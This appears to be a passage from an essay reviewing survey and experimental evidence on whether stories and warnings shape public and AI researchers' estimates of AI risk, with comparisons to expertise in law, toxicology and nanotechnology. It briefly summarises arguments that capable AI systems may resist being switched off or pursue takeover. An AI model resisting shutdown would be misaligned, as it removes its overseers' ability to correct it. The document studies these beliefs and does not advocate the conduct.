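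In a reply, Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) agreed that the public opposes such weapons in principle, but reported that support rises when a text presents them as necessary. This is more than a change of label, because telling respondents that a weapon is necessary gives them a new reason to support it. All these studies measured policy preferences, so their results don't show how likely people thought a robot uprising was.

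Storylines and pictures may have more effect together than separately. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment led by Bingaman that varied both. Support for AI was highest among people who read about social progress and saw pictures of helpful robots. It was lowest among those who read that AI might run out of control and saw menacing images such as Skynet or Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. In a thesis on the same two storylines, Obozintsev found weaker effects. Combining the storylines produced stronger positive emotions, but neither had any other discernible effect on emotions, perceptions or opinions.

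### Why surveys of viewers cannot settle it

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 American adults in spring 2020 about the media they already consumed and their beliefs about AI. Given a list of things that AI might be able to do, 19% (228 people) ticked "take over the world". Those who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to tick it than anyone else. They were 1.39 times as likely to believe that AI could replace human jobs, but people who got their information from the news were 1.45 times as likely.

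Nader and colleagues did find that people who thought AI in entertainment was realistic were 1.3 times as likely to believe in an AI takeover as those who thought it unrealistic. The evidence for this link is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.005 suggests. In the published counts, 108 of 455 people in the first group (24%) believed in a takeover, compared with 33 of 175 in the second (19%). A test on those two groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.19, so chance could easily explain the gap. The reported p-value probably reflects the many respondents who had no opinion on realism and who believed in a takeover less often than either group.

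The people who found the films realistic were also 2.8 times as likely to be optimistic about AI's future. They may have thought machines were very capable, for good or ill. People who think so would be more likely to enjoy science fiction, find it realistic and believe a takeover is possible, even if no film had ever changed their minds.

A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 shows the same difficulty with more distant technologies. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer), and people who felt more immersed in it were more supportive of making other planets habitable. Stories about uploading depict minds being imprisoned and tortured as well as enjoying a happy afterlife. If films simply taught viewers to fear what they depict, those who watched more should not have been more supportive. But enthusiasts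 for technology presumably watch more science fiction to begin with. Controlling for age, education, income and politics reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the analysis did not control for enthusiasm itself.

Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Science-fiction viewing did not predict any change in support for AI. On a five-point scale, each step up in viewing went with a change of 0.02 points (standard error 0.03). But people who followed technology news almost daily became about 0.3 points more favourable than those who rarely did. News coverage of AI was mostly positive at the time, so this result fits the idea that readers adopt the tone of what they read.

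The null result for films is little evidence about their influence during childhood, because any such influence would already have been present in the first answers. Viewing also seemed to matter in combination with other habits. It was associated with growing support among people who followed technology news closely, and with falling support among those who often talked about technology with friends and family. The falling support could mean that conversation reminds people of the frightening parts of films, but Brewer and colleagues did not record what anyone said.

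The first interview supports Yudkowsky's remark that films can come to mind without being believed. When respondents said what they first thought of about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*. With other factors held equal, these people supported AI about as much as everyone else did. People who described AI as a danger were clearly more opposed to it.

### Experts and the public on the same questions

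In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, recruited from authors and speakers at AI conferences. It published the results in April 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), covers a larger and more international group of experts. The team, at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They compared some of the responses with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. The paper also summarises a study by Bao and colleagues, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they perceived AI's risks and benefits.

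| View of AI | Experts | Public | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% | Pew |
| More concerned than excited about its growing use | 15% | 51% | Pew |
| Its benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Its risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| It could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
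| Both its risks and its benefits are high | 41% | 21% | Bao and colleagues |

*Shares of experts and the public who hold each view. The surveys differ in year, country and definition of an expert.*

Experts are far more hopeful than the public, mainly because they see more benefits, but they do not dismiss the risks. The scientists in Bao's sample were about twice as likely as the public to rate both risks and benefits as high, and Pew found that both experts and the public wanted more regulation. Field similarly found that many experts take catastrophic risks seriously but also think they are overstated.

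Experts differ among themselves, however. Among Pew's experts, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. This 27-point gap is more than two-thirds as large as the one between all experts and the public. Most of the experts were men, which explains part of the gap between experts and the public. If half the experts had been women and the answers within each sex had stayed the same, about 50% of experts would have been positive instead of 56%, still some 33 points more than the public.

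The men and women in the sample all work on AI, so technical knowledge is unlikely to be the only reason their outlooks differ. Stories are one possible explanation, but women may also work in different parts of the field or have more personal experience of harm from AI systems. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, against 4% of men.

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024), a German study, surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts about 71 possible developments, from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for likelihood within ten years, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. When judging overall value, the experts also gave risk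 only a third of the weight they gave benefit, while the public gave it half.

By this account, experts and the public would disagree about AI even if they agreed on how risky and useful it was. A story could in principle make a development seem more likely, make it seem more dangerous, or lead people to give danger more weight. Brauner and colleagues did not vary what participants read, so they cannot show what caused the differences. They also measured likelihood on a rating scale rather than as a probability, and only about 25 experts rated each development, so the comparison between experts and the public on any single development is imprecise.

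All these surveys also have a selection problem. People who expect AI to be harmful are presumably less likely to make a career in the field, and people who work in it have an interest in its success. Experts' optimism could come from technical evidence, these selection effects or more cheerful stories, and comparing averages cannot separate these causes.

### What did the 3% of researchers answer?

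In the London survey's best-known result, only 3.4% of the 3,718 researchers who answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk (about 126 people). It ranked sixteenth, far behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues contrast this with the prominence of existential risk in the media and policy, and conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a normal technology.

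Some answers suggest that researchers know the familiar stories well and have rejected them. One respondent worried about how people would use much less intelligent systems, not about a rogue superintelligence "in a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario". Another complained that the public either overhypes AI or treats it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". About 5% named hype as their main worry. These researchers may not believe the films, but at least two of them used films to explain their own views, so they were still paying attention to fiction.

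The question measured priority, though, and provides very little information about risk estimates. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 95% chance of flooding the internet with misinformation could reasonably name misinformation. The 2023 ESPAI did ask researchers for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such surveys treat respondents as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. The objection has some merit, but their own question cannot replace a forecast, since a researcher who put the risk at 0% and one who put it at 5% would give the same answer.

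The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the coding by hand, warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding both to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is still a small minority, but it would rank fourth instead of sixteenth. Some respondents who mentioned malicious use may also have had a catastrophe in mind, since Karanam found that few said what kind of misuse they meant.

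Researchers' answers varied more with their beliefs about where the technology is heading than with whether they worked in a university or a company. About half the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a human across the board, was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not inevitable. Hype was named by 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Like the clusters in Field's survey, these figures show only that the opinions are correlated.

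The researchers' 3.4% would be stronger evidence that they resist stories if the public's figure were much higher. No survey has asked both groups exactly the same question, but Brewer and colleagues' open question about what first comes to mind allows a rough comparison. Of their 1,936 respondents, 56 (2.9%) mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. They answered in 2020, before ChatGPT, and the question measured attention rather than worry, so the similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence. Still, the results suggest that few people, whether researchers or not, mention extinction when asked an open question.

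The London researchers and the British public also picked the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed only lower down, where the public's fourth choice was worse customer service and the researchers' was less social contact. The comparison is approximate because the researchers came from 92 countries, although those based in Britain answered much like the rest. The agreement is also hard to interpret because all three harms are already happening and get plenty of news coverage, so both groups may have learned about them from experience or from the same headlines.

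## Does expertise protect against cultural influence in other fields?

Few experiments have directly tested whether AI researchers' knowledge protects them from the influence of stories about AI. Psychologists and political scientists have studied other professionals, including judges and toxicologists, since at least the early 1990s. Most of this research examines the influence of people's values or employers rather than the stories they have read, but it can still show whether knowing a subject protects a person's judgements about it from influences unrelated to the evidence.

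The best-known theory in this area is cultural cognition, the claim that people fit their beliefs about risk to the values of their group. Someone whose friends all distrust regulation has a social reason to doubt that a pollutant is dangerous, because she could lose their respect by saying it is. Even if she is unaware of this motive, she may find the reassuring studies more convincing and look harder for faults in the others.

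Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, measures cultural values on two scales. One runs from hierarchy, the view that authority should follow clear social roles, to egalitarianism. The other runs from individualism, the view that people should look after their own well-being without interference, to communitarianism. Hierarchical individualists tend to worry less about climate change and nuclear power than egalitarian communitarians do.

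Intelligence does not seem to help. Kahan and others have found that the people best at analytical reasoning are the most divided by their values on such issues, presumably because they are better at defending what they already believe. Mathematical ability alone would therefore not protect an AI researcher. If the theory is right, the tribal debate that Field described could distort researchers' estimates more than a film would, since no one is punished for disagreeing with a film.

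### Judges and lawyers

*“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether professional training limits this effect. State judges, lawyers, law students and members of the American public ruled on two invented cases in which the law was ambiguous. In one, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve near the Mexican border. Participants had to decide whether this broke a ban on depositing "junk" or "debris".

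Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people who were crossing the border illegally. The others read that the defendants were construction workers who would drink the water themselves while building a border fence. The defendants' identity made no difference to the legal question, but it changed whose side a guilty verdict would favour. The design resembles an experiment on stories, because only the characters changed and the relevant facts stayed the same.

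Among the public, 77% of hierarchical individualists thought that the aid workers had broken the law, but 41% thought that the construction workers had. Egalitarian communitarians leaned the other way, as 52% thought that the aid workers had broken the law and 74% thought that the construction workers had. There was a smaller effect of the same kind in the other case, which involved a police officer who had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre that either provided information on abortion services or counselled women against abortion.

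| Group | People | Effect of values on rulings | Difference from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 ± 6 | – |
| Law students | 284 | 12 ± 14 | 10 ± 15 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 ± 14 | 20 ± 16 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 ± 12 | 27 ± 14 |

*How much likelier people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values, in percentage points, averaged over both cases, with 95% confidence intervals. From Kahan and colleagues.*

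Kahan and colleagues tested the differences between the groups directly, which avoids the error that Gelman and Stern described. Judges and lawyers both differed significantly from the public. The students' result is compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as the public's.

The experiment does not prove that judges and lawyers are immune. The lawyers' confidence interval extends to 16 points, nearly three-quarters of the effect on the public. The judges' results were 20 times as likely with a true effect of zero as with one of ten points, but only 2.7 times as likely as with one of five points. Selection could also explain part of their resistance, since people who already reason this way may be more likely to enter the profession and rise in it.

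The same participants rated how serious several risks to society were, including global warming and the legalisation of marijuana, on an eight-point scale. Judges and lawyers with different values rated these risks differently, as members of the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgement protects people only when they are doing the kind of reasoning their profession trained them to do.

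That conclusion is plausible, but the two halves of the study are not strictly comparable. The legal cases were a randomised experiment, whereas the risk ratings only show that values and concern are correlated. Judges with different values may read different newspapers, which could explain some of the correlation. The ratings also measured how concerned judges were rather than how probable they thought the harms were.

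### Scientists judging risks in their own fields

Several surveys suggest that scientists' views of a hazard in their own field depend on their values or their employer. If so, training does not protect people from such influences on every question within their profession.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. The difference need not reflect bias in either group, since biologists know more about what radiation does to living things and engineers know more about how a container might fail. Selection could also contribute, because people uneasy about nuclear power probably seldom become nuclear engineers.

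Experts who agree about a hazard may still want different rules. In *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Silva and Jenkins-Smith studied which radiation protection standards experts prefer in technical communities that are already polarised. This preference depends partly on how much risk a person thinks it fair to impose on others, which measuring radiation cannot determine. Differences in values are therefore less surprising in these policy preferences than in risk estimates.

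Toxicology is a better test because researchers asked toxicologists about technical judgements. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared members of the US Society of Toxicology with the public. The toxicologists' answers differed according to whether they worked in industry, universities or government, and they were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) repeated the survey in Canada and found that toxicologists' technical judgements were associated with their employer, gender and worldview.

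The toxicologists thought differently from the public. In both countries, the public paid little attention to dose, although whether a chemical does harm usually depends on how much of it a person takes in. The Canadian public also had great confidence in animal studies that found a chemical caused cancer, whereas many toxicologists thought such results were weak evidence about humans. So training had changed how toxicologists thought, though it had not made them agree. These surveys are correlational, however. An industry toxicologist may play down a risk to suit her employer, but she may also know more about the product, or have gone into industry because she already thought chemicals were safe.

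Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, is closer to AI because it was new when researchers surveyed its experts. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked 363 leading US nanoscientists and 1,015 American adults identically worded questions. The scientists were more hopeful about the benefits and less concerned about five of seven possible drawbacks, including loss of privacy and jobs, but more concerned about pollution and health. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007), 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public thought new kinds of pollution might emerge, while over 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public saw a possible risk to health.

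Scheufele and colleagues think the two groups were following different discussions. Scientists and regulators were debating the lack of research on whether nanomaterials are toxic, but news coverage was mostly positive and the public heard little about the debate. If so, both groups were reacting to what they had read, and the scientists' sources were better informed.

The pattern may depend on the country or on who counts as an expert. *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007) reported that the public in Switzerland was more concerned than experts. The study surveyed 375 lay people but only 46 experts, who were not randomly selected.

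One item on the American list, "nanobots", came almost directly from science fiction. Swarms of self-replicating robots had recently been the villains of Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002). The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative reported in *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009) that about one in ten members of the public and one in twenty researchers considered nanobots a risk. Both groups ranked it last. The researchers were more sceptical, as one would expect if knowledge protects people from the influence of fiction, but the survey did not record who had read such stories, and it does not show that the 5% of researchers who saw a risk were wrong.

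Ho, Scheufele and Corley (2011), in *Value Predispositions, Mass Media, and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology*, found that the benefits both experts and the public saw in nanotechnology were related to their use of science media, their trust in scientists and their deference to scientific authority. The links were weaker among experts, which fits the idea that the media influence experts, but less than the public. Another possible explanation is that nearly all experts follow science news and trust scientists, so they differ too little on these measures for a strong correlation to appear, however much the news influences them.

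Values were also related to the 363 nanoscientists' support for regulation, which is again a policy preference rather than a risk estimate. Economically conservative scientists supported regulation less, as did men. Gender, discipline and values together accounted for about 16% of the variation in support, and general views of the technology's risks and benefits added another 7%. These figures exaggerate the importance of values if values also shape how risky the technology seems, because the analysis attributed any shared variation to the variables entered first, which included values.

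### Does knowledge stop people from learning errors from fiction?

Fiction can mislead people about facts they already know. In *Creating Illusions of Knowledge* (2013), Fazio, Barber and colleagues gave participants a general-knowledge test and, two weeks later, stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, participants repeated some of these errors, and the stories misled them as much about facts they had known as about other facts. They repeated errors even on questions they had first answered correctly and with the highest confidence.

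Deeper knowledge helps somewhat. In *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion* (2017), Cantor and Marsh gave graduate students in biology and history questions that contained false assumptions. One question was which US state the forty-niners had searched for oil in, when they were searching for gold. Students overlooked fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them afterwards, but they still missed some.

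Both experiments tested simple facts that people could have remembered, and they support the claim that stories can cause people to learn errors about such facts. Researchers estimating the risk from AI can't check a story against a correct figure they remember, which could leave them more exposed to its influence. But a false detail from a film may have little effect on an estimate that depends on dozens of considerations.

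### Settled methods and quick feedback

Training seems to protect people from cultural influence most in fields that have settled methods and where practitioners soon find out whether they were right. Kahan and colleagues explain this using the work of Howard Margolis, who studied disagreements between experts and the public about risk. In his view, much of expertise is pattern recognition. A strong chess player recognizes a good position because it resembles others that have led to wins, and a doctor uses her first guess at a disease to decide which tests to order. Experts learn which patterns to trust by reviewing their successes and failures, which they can't do, even after long experience, if they never find out how their judgements turned out.

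Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews, ideologies and values influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise.

This would explain most of the results. Lawyers share a method for reading statutes but have none for estimating the harm from marijuana. Toxicologists can measure what a dose does to a rat but can rarely test whether it has the same effect on people. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, so no expert will learn during her career whether a repository was as safe as she predicted. When Scheufele and colleagues surveyed nanoscientists, there was little research on the health risks of nanotechnology.

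Judges fit the feedback condition less well. An appeal court can overturn a ruling, but no event will ever reveal whether a water container is really "junk", so judges mostly learn whether other lawyers agree with them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of settled methods than for that of quick feedback. It also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and a whole profession could agree and be mistaken. None of these studies varied how much feedback experts received, so the condition fits past results but has not been tested here as a cause.

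### How far does the comparison apply to AI?

Machine-learning researchers can often train a model and see within hours or weeks whether a change improved it. That feedback should make them good judges of which techniques will work, and hard to mislead with a film about how neural networks learn. Forecasts of catastrophe have no past cases to check against and no standard method, and nobody would survive to learn from a correct forecast of extinction. Specialists in AI safety know the arguments better than other researchers do, but they also have no past cases to practise on.

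Forecasters get feedback on some parts of the forecast, such as how soon AI systems will acquire a given ability or whether they resist being switched off in tests. A researcher who builds her estimate from these parts may have some protection against cultural influence. She still has to judge how behaviour in a test carries over to much more capable systems in the real world, much as toxicologists have to judge how results in rats carry over to people.

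There are good reasons to compare AI with these fields. AI, like nanotechnology in 2007, is a new technology whose experts often have a financial or professional interest in its success. As with nuclear waste, no one has experienced the worst possible outcomes. Toxicologists have disagreed along the lines of employer and worldview even about technical questions in their own field, so the comparison can't be dismissed just because AI researchers, unlike the judges who rated climate change, are answering questions about their own subject.

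The comparison also has serious weaknesses. Kahan and colleagues deliberately chose risks already known to divide people with different values. AI risk may not divide researchers along the same lines, and if it doesn't, cultural cognition predicts a smaller effect. Some of the variation among experts may also reflect real knowledge, as with the biologists and engineers. The most important weakness is that this research concerns the influence of values and employers rather than stories. A researcher could put the risk at 1% because she works for an AI company and her friends laugh at higher figures, without any film having influenced her. The research on other professions therefore gives more reason to doubt that AI researchers are immune to outside influence than to think that fiction affects their estimates.

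If feedback protects experts, a story should influence the same researcher less on questions where they get feedback than on questions where they don't. The alarming and plain texts proposed earlier could be used to test this. After reading one of them, AI researchers would estimate both the risk of extinction and the chance that a model passes a particular test within a year. The alarming text should raise the extinction estimate, measured in log-odds, and barely change the estimate about the test. If it changed both equally, or neither, feedback would probably not be the explanation.

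## Do stories and warnings change AI researchers' views?

No experiment has tested this question directly. The closest evidence comes from part of Field's survey, in which he randomly assigned AI experts one of four short readings. In one, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, argues that a very capable machine may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Another was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that focuses on technologies other than AI. The most story-like reading came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Field chose it for its vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The baseline was a WIRED news article that described a way to block malicious uses of AI without discussing AGI or existential risk.

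Before and after the reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Of the 111 participants, 87 continued past the reading. On average they became slightly more concerned, agreeing a little less that catastrophic risks are overstated and a little more that technical researchers should worry about them. But these shifts were too small to distinguish from chance, and people who read Aschenbrenner's scenario responded much like those who read the news article.

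Field suggests that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. That may be true, but with about 22 people per reading, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the groups had clearly differed, random assignment would have supported the claim that the readings affected agreement, but not that they affected risk estimates, since Field didn't ask for probabilities. It would still have been hard to tell whether storytelling caused the difference, because the readings also differed in subject and argument.

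Participants also rated how plausible and convincing they found the reading, and Russell's scored highest. Some written comments suggest that a warning can lose credibility by resembling a familiar story. One participant objected that the reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another compared its extrapolations to those in the books of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who predicts human-level AI from trends in computing power. A third participant, when asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies".

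If many researchers think this way, films about killer machines could lower experts' risk estimates by making warnings sound like film plots. Field suspects that cartoonish public versions of the danger put experts off the technical literature. In the 2023 ESPAI, 55% of the 671 researchers who answered a related question thought people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But that question didn't mention fiction, and Field published only some of the comments, so nobody knows how common this reaction is.

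### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares asked the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026 for probabilities. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

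| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

*Changes in the estimated probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the argument. From Kestin and Soares.*

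These results are only weak evidence that expertise protects people from a persuasive speaker. An "expert" here was anyone who claimed expert-level familiarity with the argument that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so an activist who had read all of Yudkowsky's essays but never trained a model could qualify. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers, in any subject. Well-informed attendees had also met the argument before, so their views may have changed less because little was new to them, rather than because they resisted it.

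The four-point fall among the experts came from two people. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares scored each answer at the middle of its range, so a move from 40–60% to 20–40% counts as 20 points. Two people each making such a move would lower the average of ten people by four points. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. They acknowledge that the evidence for any downward trend is weak.

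The study had no control group, so it can't separate the talk's effect from demand effects. The speaker was also one of the two people who analysed the results. Attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and those who found the talk surprising might have concluded that they had known little beforehand. That would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts.

The least familiar attendees also gained the most confidence in their estimates, about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. They may have understood the question better after an hour of discussion, or become surer because they had mostly heard one side. The result concerns a book and its author's arguments together, so it can't show how much the book's fictional disaster scenario contributed.

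### What do researchers say persuades them?

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers individually for 40 to 60 minutes each. Of these, 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off.

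*Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reported that the interviewees were divided over both arguments. Those who disagreed mostly gave engineering reasons. They expected designers to choose objectives that avoid the problem, or testing to catch it before release. Some thought the field would solve it in the normal course of development. Others said that people have conflicting goals too, and that society copes with them.

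Gates contacted 86 of the interviewees five to six months after their interviews, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. An hour of conversation gives people more time to reconsider than Field's short reading did, although forecasters have held much longer structured debates about AI risk.

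These figures are weak evidence of persuasion. Gates asked only whether the interview had a lasting effect, so a researcher who had become more sceptical could also answer yes. Gates had no comparison group, and some people may have said yes out of politeness. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced selection by interest in the subject. But Gates admitted on the forum LessWrong that very few people accepted and that those who did were probably friendlier than average.

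The transcripts offer some evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Thirty interviewees said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date for it. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of these nine transcripts and found that the date came after the denial, which suggests that those interviewees had changed their minds. This is a change in expectations about AI progress, not in risk estimates, though the two may be linked. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concluded that believing AGI will happen is close to a precondition for worrying about it.

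Researchers who were not interested in working on alignment often said that they had other priorities, or that they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Those who were interested wanted to know more or to have a specific research question to work on.

*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* describes a pilot study with a similar result. About 28 machine-learning researchers rated eight essays and talks on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fears. They ranked researcher Jacob Steinhardt's series of posts about why larger models behave in unexpected ways first and philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI last. Russell's essay,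 the favourite among Field's four readings, came fifth.

The pilot measured how much researchers liked the pieces, not whether the pieces changed their beliefs. A commenter noted that some of the best-liked pieces were also less insistent about existential risk, so the researchers may have preferred a milder conclusion and not just a more technical style. The researchers also all read the pieces in the same order, so an early piece could have affected their reaction to a later one.

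People also don't always know what persuades them. A scientist has a professional reason to say she responds to data, not drama, and she may sincerely believe it. Gates's follow-up gives a small reason for caution about such statements, since none of the dozen or so interviewees who reported doing something new at work had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research.

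A researcher may also accept an argument without changing priorities. The 2023 ESPAI presented a summary of Russell's argument, and 54% of respondents said the problem it described was very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on this problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

### Did the warnings of 2023 raise researchers' estimates?

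If public warnings strongly influence researchers, their risk estimates should have risen between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys. In that time, ChatGPT came out, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so AI researchers very likely knew about the statement.

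The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% in both years, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. But only 149 people answered this question in 2022, so given the sampling error, the true mean could have fallen by about three points or risen by about four. These results are evidence against a dramatic change, but they don't rule out a smaller effect from the warnings.

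By December 2024 the median had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey. The mean was 18.3%, only about two points higher than in 2023. The doubling probably overstates the shift. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their answers or different people respond.

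These surveys measured researchers' probability estimates, but they can't show whether warnings changed them. AI Impacts surveyed a different sample each time, and the technology, the news and researchers' own experience with AI models also changed between surveys. A delayed response to the warnings of 2023 would look the same as a response to the better models of 2024.

### Why do people who know the arguments worry more?

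In Field's survey, people who knew more about AI safety tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. People familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (29% compared with 41%).

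Many participants did not know these ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field exaggerates slightly in the abstract by saying that only 21% had heard of it.

Other surveys found similar results. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers who had thought more about AI risks seemed to estimate a higher probability of extinction. Gates found that interviewees who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, and described the link as weak but fairly consistent.

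Field thinks that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. This is plausible for the off switch, because someone who has never considered why a machine might resist being turned off may see the switch as an obvious solution, and learning about that possibility could change her mind. But the same correlation between unfamiliarity and scepticism would appear if people who already dismissed the risk were less likely to read about AI safety than people who were already worried.

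Field's recruitment method could also have produced part of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers in his sample had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported his study. The sample seems to have included only seven or eight safety researchers, but their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics. Across the whole sample, the correlation between agreeing with that statement and knowing about instrumental convergence was −0.23. If the safety researchers knew the term about two standard deviations better than everyone else, they alone would produce a correlation of about that size.

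The correlation is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, which is the square of the correlation. The comparison for scalable oversight is also based on few people, since 15% of those who knew the term is only three or four.

People who know the vocabulary of AI safety may also have been exposed to its stories. Field asked how familiar respondents were with "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. A researcher who knows the phrase well has probably spent time among people who discuss such ideas, and may have picked up their scenarios, jokes and favourite novels along with their arguments. Field's measure of familiarity can't separate the effects of these stories from those of the arguments.

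The Harvard survey only partly supports the idea that learning the arguments about AI risk raises concern. Newcomers gave higher estimates after the talk. But if learning the arguments raised estimates permanently, attendees who already knew them well should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they did not. Either the effect of a first encounter fades, or the newcomers who chose to attend a talk on human extinction were already unusually worried.

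There is little reason to attribute researchers' concern to technical ignorance, because two studies point in different directions. In Field's survey, the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. Gates found that interviewees who accepted the risk arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 in size) and to have better citation records. However, Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

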